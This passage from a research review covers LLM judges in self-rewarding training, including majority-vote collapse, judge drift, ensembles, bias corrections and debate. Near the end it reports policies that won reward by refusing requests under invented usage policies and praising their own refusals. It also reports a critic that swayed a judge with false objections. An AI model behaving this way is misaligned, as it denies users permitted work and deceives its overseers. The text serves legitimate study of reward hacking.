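where the judge's accuracy is measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. Here the judge solved 93% of problems, so its false-positive rate couldn't exceed 7%.

The conditions were unusually favourable, because the judge was right 93% of the time and the policy, with its reasoning turned off, was right only 20% of the time. A developer who trains a model at the limit of its ability won't have a judge so much better than the policy. In Zhou's programming test, a judge picked the best of 16 candidate programs. When a judge with eight billion parameters had to write its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 points to 23. The same requirement raised the gap from 59 points to 64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which was usually wrong itself.

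The method also works only when answers can be matched with each other. Two good letters of condolence may have no sentence in common, so a judge can't reject one just because it would have written the other.

### Confident mistakes

In some self-rewarding methods, the model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. No judge assesses the finished answers, so an answer can't win by looking convincing. But if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake becomes the answer key. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study the effects of such mistakes in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*.

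Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and each answer's reward is its share of all the attempts. If $x$ is the share of wrong answers, replicator dynamics give

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2x-1)$$

The wrong answer becomes more common if the model starts out giving it more than 50% of the time, and dies out if it starts below that. The equation does not depend on which answer is correct, so training improves the model on questions it usually gets right and makes it worse on the rest.

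Tan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Before training, a small Qwen model got 41.5% of its attempts at arithmetic problems right, and on 89.2% of problems at least one of 16 attempts was right. After training on its own majority answers, the figures were 57.4% and 60.2%. The model became more accurate on average, but it gave the same answer to a problem nearly every time and no longer produced the right answers that had appeared in a minority of attempts. Training with correct rewards raised both figures above 93%.

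Training a model on its own scores for finished answers can work less well than training it on its majority answers. On six collections of competition problems, training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on its majority answers raised its accuracy from 25.7% to 33.0%, while training it on its judgments of individual answers lowered accuracy to 13.4%. On simpler arithmetic problems, however, training on individual judgments raised accuracy from 41.5% to 48.3%.

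### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan and colleagues describe the bias with three measures. Let $r_i$ be the reward for answer $i$, $r_i^*$ the correct reward (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the model's own attempts alone would give. The first two measures are averages over a group of answers:

$$\text{noise} = \text{average of } |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \text{average of } |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

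Noise measures how wrong the rewards are, and coupling measures how closely they follow the model's own verdicts. Coupling is exactly 1 when a single model votes on its own answers.

The third measure, skew, is the ratio of under-reward (rewards that are too low) to over-reward (rewards that are too high), minus the ratio that random errors would produce. Random errors would affect right and wrong answers at the same rate, so a model that is right 60% of the time would have an expected ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If its actual ratio were 0.5, the skew would be −1. A negative skew means that the rewards lean more towards over-rewarding than random errors would make them.

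These measures normally move together, so the researchers separated them by training the small Qwen model on arithmetic and corrupting the correct rewards in controlled ways. Random flips changed the noise, uneven flips changed the skew, and tying the errors to the model's current answers changed the coupling.

As the noise increased, learning slowed, final accuracy fell, and beyond some level training collapsed. The lower final accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result that mild random errors only slow learning, because a run of fixed length can end before a slow-learning model reaches its maximum accuracy.

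Coupling amplified whatever the model already believed. It improved training when the majority answer was right and harmed it when the majority was wrong.

With the total noise held constant, over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding. Rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat the mistake, while failing to reward a right answer means the model misses a chance to learn from it.

In a further test, the researchers corrected some of the errors in majority-vote rewards during training:

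| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting half of the over-rewards helped more than correcting every under-reward. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because majority voting produces more over-rewards than under-rewards. It makes errors only when the majority answer is wrong, and then there are at least as many rewarded wrong answers as unrewarded right ones. The experiment with constant noise is the fairer comparison, and it also suggests that over-rewards do more harm.

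### Why an ensemble helped here

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to train several copies of the model together. In the main version, two copies each write eight answers to a question, and the most common of the sixteen answers becomes the answer key. An answer's reward depends partly on whether it matches the key and partly on its share of the sixteen. Matching the key counts for more when the answers agree more. When they agree less, the method also uses fewer of the majority answers for training. The two copies train on different questions, which keeps them from becoming too alike, and the developer merges them into one model at the end.

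On the six collections of competition problems, the ensemble reached 37.5%. That was 2.2 percentage points above the best other self-rewarding method (35.3%) and 1.4 points below training with verified answers (38.9%).

The remaining shortfall was much larger on the arithmetic problems, where a version with four copies reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for verified rewards. Most of the improvement came from pooling the four copies' votes, which alone raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%.

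Both studies had several models vote. Zhou's panel voted on whether a finished answer looked right, and a convincing mistake could win every vote. In Tan and colleagues' method, the models instead vote by producing their own answers, so a mistake gains votes only if several models make it independently.

Suppose one model gives the right answer 40% of the time and answers 112 the other 60%. A second model is also right 40% of the time but answers 98 the other 60%. Voting alone, each model would reward its own mistake. If their votes are pooled equally, the right answer wins with 40%, because each mistake gets only 30%. If both models made the same mistake, it would get 60% of the pooled votes, and the pool would be no better than either model alone.

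The ensemble therefore helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and these copies, which had started out identical, made many of the same ones. During training, the pool's most common answer was right only about 2 to 5 percentage points more often than the average copy's. Models from different companies might differ more, but developers couldn't easily merge them into one model afterwards.

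### When the judge changes too

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) examines the effect of updating the judge along with the policy, using a toy simulation without language. An "answer" is a string of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so only 4,096 answers are possible. Each has a fixed true quality that the judge has no access to. The policy and the judge are small, separate neural networks. The judge partly agrees with true quality at first and is then updated on the policy's answers.

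In the basic version, true quality rose in the first round and then barely changed, while the judge's scores kept rising. By the third round, the policy was giving almost the same answer every time. The judge was then learning from an ever narrower range of answers, and its agreement with true quality declined.

Sarr tried several changes and reports the best setting for each. The table shows averages at the end of training. The last column is the correlation between the judge's ranking of all answers and the true ranking.

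| Version | True quality | Judge's agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated with every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Judge never updated | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, with corrections from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge continually corrected with true labels | 2.21 | 0.99 |

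Slower updates helped because the policy kept exploring for longer under a judge that had drifted less. Averaging several judges mainly improved the runs that would otherwise have gone badly, and it didn't raise the best result. The differences are suggestive, but the basic version had only five runs, and one was unusually poor. Freezing the judge kept it accurate but hardly improved the policy.

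Experiments with real language models show a much larger benefit from freezing. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on its own verdicts about whether its answers were safe, and used GPT-5 to check the results. At first, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Over three rounds of normal self-rewarding training, the share of safe answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%.

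The researchers then corrupted some of the verdicts, but only in the first round. With 80.6% of the first-round verdicts correct, the model ended about where it began. With 72.1% correct, it lost 13.3 points, and with 17% correct, only 11.6% of its final answers were safe. So for this model and task, training went from improving the model to making it worse somewhere between 85% and 72% correct verdicts.

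To measure how much of the damage came from the changing judge, Zhu and colleagues continued training from the same corrupted first update, with either the current model or a saved copy of the original model judging the later rounds. At 72.1%, the model lost a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. At 17%, it lost 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. The false verdicts stopped after the first round, so the later decline with the changing judge came from the damage the first update had done to that judge.

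Training a model on its own verdicts can make it a worse judge because it uses the same parameters for answering and judging. The researchers prove that if a corrupted update points away from the direction that would improve judging, a small enough step along that update makes judging worse. The proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't establish that the damage must accumulate.

Some models collapse without deliberate corruption. In three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, a smaller Llama model's share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Its verdicts had initially agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time. The researchers reduced this damage by measuring which changes to the model would alter its verdicts on 16 sample answers and halving that part of every update. With this fix, the smaller model ended at 84.4% safe answers. The larger model, which had been improving without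 the fix, finished only 0.3 points lower with it.

However, freezing the judge is not always best. When the larger Llama model trained on uncorrupted verdicts, it scored 0.7 points lower with a frozen judge than with the ordinary loop. Freezing can do more harm when the policy starts making new kinds of mistakes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that agents trained with a frozen critic, a model that comments on their attempts, finished with lower scores than agents whose critic kept learning. In a simulated online shop, the agents with the frozen critic did well early on but fell behind later. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that updating the judge on the policy's latest answers worked better than updating it on old ones, and that using old answers could make the judge worse.

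The judge's training signal may matter more than whether the judge learns at all. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a policy that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the policy but doesn't use the judge's own verdicts as its training labels.

A small number of known answers can also keep a model accurate when it trains on its own verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations first became more accurate. Much later in training, its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward was still rising. Including prompts with known correct answers prevented the collapse, even when they made up only 1% of the total.

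## Correcting the judge

Researchers usually test a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers written in advance. This takes much less compute than training a policy against the judge, but it is a weaker test, because training keeps shifting the policy's answers toward those the judge scores highly.

### What averaging can cancel

The simplest correction is to average several judges. Suppose two answers are equally good, and three judges have biases of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 in log-odds towards the first one. They pick it 57.4%, 47.5% and 45.0% of the time. The average is 50.0%, so the biases cancel. If all three judges have a bias of +0.3, the average is 57.4%, the same as with one judge.

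A majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If the three judges each pick the first answer 57.4% of the time and their random errors are independent, the first answer wins the vote 61.1% of the time. A single judge would need a bias of 0.45 to produce that result. This happens because voting removes some of the random error that had been masking part of the bias.

A judge's bias generally has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging $k$ judges leaves the shared part unchanged. If the individual parts are unrelated, averaging shrinks their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so for nine judges with individual parts of about 0.3, the average of those parts would be about 0.1.

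Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)φ}$$

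The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers.

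Some of these errors come from sentences that are hard to classify rather than from favouritism. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a set of preference comparisons. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also reports that using judges from different model families doesn't make their errors independent when they share a prompt.

Choosing a stronger judge helps somewhat. In the same paper, swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of a small Qwen model's verdicts, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of those from stronger MiniMax models.

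### What agreement can't reveal

Suppose three judges all prefer answer A to answer B by 0.3 in log-odds. A may be better by 0.3, or the answers may be equally good and the judges may share a bias of 0.3 toward A. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the verdicts can distinguish the two cases.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by adding an assumption. Its method starts with several judges' scores for many answers. It separates out direct links between individual judges, then looks for hidden factors that move many judges' scores together. It assumes that the strongest of these factors is quality, and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. On 12 public benchmarks, all with fixed answers, the method reduced error by up to 26.8%.

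If a preference for long answers affected the scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality. Agreement between the judges can't reveal this error, so when the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers rated by people to identify the right factor.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

UDA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a small neural network to correct each judge's verdicts. It works on Elo ratings, which change after every comparison:

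$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(s - \hat p)$$

Here $R_A$ is model A's rating, $s$ is 1 if the judge picks A's answer and 0 if not, and $\hat p$ is A's predicted chance of winning, given the current ratings. $K$ sets the size of the change and is normally 32, so beating an equally rated model adds 16 points.

The network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then sets a new $K$ and replaces $s$ with a value between 0 and 1. For example, if A's answer closely resembled the judge's own, the network might lower $K$ to 20 and $s$ to 0.6, and A's win would add only 2 points.

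The network is trained without human labels. Ten models judged one another's answers, giving 450,000 verdicts, and the network learned to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings. On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose by 24.7%, from 0.651 to 0.812. Some of the fall in spread may come from smaller rating changes compressing all the ratings, but compression alone wouldn't improve the correlation.

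Averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA therefore seems most useful to a developer who lacks the resources to run all ten judges on every new comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that couldn't see the judge's own answer. It reduced the spread among judges by 66.2%, slightly more than the first version did, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, well below that of the uncorrected judges.

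The team proves, for a simplified version of the method, that the total size of the judges' biases can't increase. Suppose each judge moves halfway to the average. Biases of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 are then halved, and the total falls from 0.6 to 0.3. But biases of 0, +0.3 and +0.6 become +0.15, +0.3 and +0.45, so the total is still 0.9 and the one unbiased judge has become biased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may over-correct a good judge such as GPT-4o or reinforce a shared bias. They tested it only on fixed answers.

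### Steering a judge away from its own answers

Another approach changes the judge's internal activity while it reads the answers. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. When Llama preferred its own summary, that preference counted as warranted if a panel of three other models agreed, and as unwarranted if the panel preferred GPT-3.5's.

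The researchers recorded the judge's internal activity during biased and unbiased verdicts and subtracted the biased average from the unbiased average. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the judge's activity at one layer to push it towards unbiased verdicts. In a second version, they adjusted the vector step by step until it made the judge more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary. They built each version twice, once with the judge shown who wrote each summary and once with that information hidden. For comparison, they also retrained the judge with DPO.

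The last column of the table is calculated for 300 invented verdicts: 100 unwarranted self-preferences, 100 warranted ones and 100 correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. Without correction, 200 of these verdicts are right.

| Correction | Unwarranted self-preferences reversed | Warranted self-preferences reversed | Correct choices of GPT-3.5 reversed | Right verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
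| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Adjusted vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 62 |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unwarranted self-preferences, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the warranted ones. The averaged vectors made the judge reject nearly all of its own summaries, good or bad. None of the vectors made the judge more accurate overall on this mix of verdicts. DPO did, although it corrected only half of the unwarranted self-preferences. A vector would do better where most self-preferences were unwarranted.

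In one experiment, adding a reminder about self-preference to the judge's prompt reversed none of the cases of unwarranted self-preference. The experiment covered one small judge, one kind of task and fixed answers.

### Changing the question

Other changes to the prompt have worked better. Yang and colleagues, who measured self-preference in 20 models, had judges pick the better of two answers on each of five criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on at least three won overall. For four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

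One judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, accounts for much of the 31.5% average reduction in bias. Its bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. On pairs where one answer was clearly better, the judges still chose that answer about as often as before. All these tests used fixed answers.

Voting across criteria doesn't itself remove favouritism. If a judge favours its own answer by 0.3 on every criterion and its random errors are independent, it will pick that answer on 57% of single criteria but in 64% of votes across five criteria. Any benefit must come from the narrower questions. Yang and colleagues suggest these make it harder for one familiar feature of style to affect the whole judgment.

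A judge can also review its own verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a general instruction to look for any systematic bias worked nearly as well for Claude Opus 4.6 as an instruction that named the bias. This is useful because a developer often doesn't know which biases a judge has. Telling the judge that the verdict was its own rather than someone else's changed how well it reviewed the verdict by at most 0.8 percentage points. These tests, too, used fixed answers.

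### Retraining the judge

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, used three stages to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to be a better judge. They first trained it on examples that contained a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. They then applied DPO to pairs of judgments about the same answers. For these pairs, they varied features such as the answers' order, length, formatting and source model, and treated the judgment that these changes didn't affect as the preferred one. Finally, they rewarded the model when its scores for single answers agreed with its choices between pairs.

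With FairJudge, agreement with human verdicts rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the DPO stage, which targets bias, it was 75.7%, so that stage added only about one percentage point. Agreement is an indirect measure of favouritism, though, because a judge can become less biased without agreeing with people much more often. The share of cases in which the model's scores and pairwise choices matched rose from 60.6% to 65.5%. The researchers present FairJudge as a source of training rewards but tested it only on fixed answers.

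*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses reinforcement learning. The developers add misleading cues to pairs of answers without changing which one is better, and reward the judge for still choosing the better answer.

A retrained judge can inherit the favouritism of the model that supplied its training verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small Mistral model on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. The trained model preferred GPT-4's answers to other models' answers 75.3% of the time, compared with 62.8% for people. The difference in log-odds, a measure of its favouritism towards GPT-4, is about 0.59.

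Their correction, AGDe-Judge, uses a second, cheaper model as an assistant. The assistant first judges the same pairs as GPT-4. The researchers train a separate model on the verdicts where the two agree, and use it to estimate the quality gap between the answers in each pair. They discard pairs with a small or negative gap, where GPT-4's verdict is least reliable. The assistant then lists serious flaws in the remaining answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanations to account for them. Finally, the researchers train the Mistral model on the cleaned data.

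With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, GPT-4's share of wins fell to 68.7%, reducing the favouritism to about 0.26. The researchers also used a harder test, in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer in each pair. The judge's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, still worse than guessing. Correcting only the verdicts raised it to 27.4%, and correcting only the explanations to 33.5%, so the judge had learned some of its bias from the explanations.

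Changing the teacher removed even more of the favouritism. A Mistral model trained only on GPT-3.5's verdicts gave GPT-4 66.5% of the wins, but it was less accurate on most of the standard tests. AGDe-Judge's advantage is keeping most of the judging ability learned from GPT-4. The experiments again used only fixed answers.

### Training a policy against the judge

A judge's good results on fixed answers may not carry over when it is used to train another model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first by copying the reference judge's reasoning. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in how closely they agreed with the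 reference judge on fixed answers.

The team trained policies against both kinds of judge. With judges that scored immediately, the policy's reward kept rising while its scores from the reference judge began to fall. Giving these judges written rubrics from the reference judge didn't solve the problem. With judges that reasoned first, the policies scored very highly with the reference judge too.

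But the policies had achieved this by refusing the request, claiming it broke a usage policy they had invented, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. The reference judge gave these answers high scores even though its prompt included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Reasoning had corrected the simpler judges' weakness, but the policy then learned to exploit another. Several stronger judges shared this second weakness, so adding GPT-4.1 to a panel wouldn't have exposed it.

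Researchers have tested a few other corrections while training a policy, including Zhou's judge that answers first and Tan and colleagues' pooled votes. Reward penalties and robust Nash methods change the policy's objective instead of the judge.

Debate also leaves the judge unchanged, but gives it a critic's objections to read before it decides. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary training against the same judge, a weaker Gemini model that could solve about two-thirds of the maths problems. With ordinary training, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on verified answers.

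The slower decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then. With an even weaker judge, the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but letting the policy reply to the criticism made up for this.

The word limits that kept the critic from exploiting the judge's preference for length also leave less room for useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the policy became more accurate but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections. Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems and restricted the policy's reasoning, which may explain the difference. Both experiments used maths problems, where an objection is either right or wrong. A critic may help less when the judge prefers a certain tone or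 style, because there is no error to point out.
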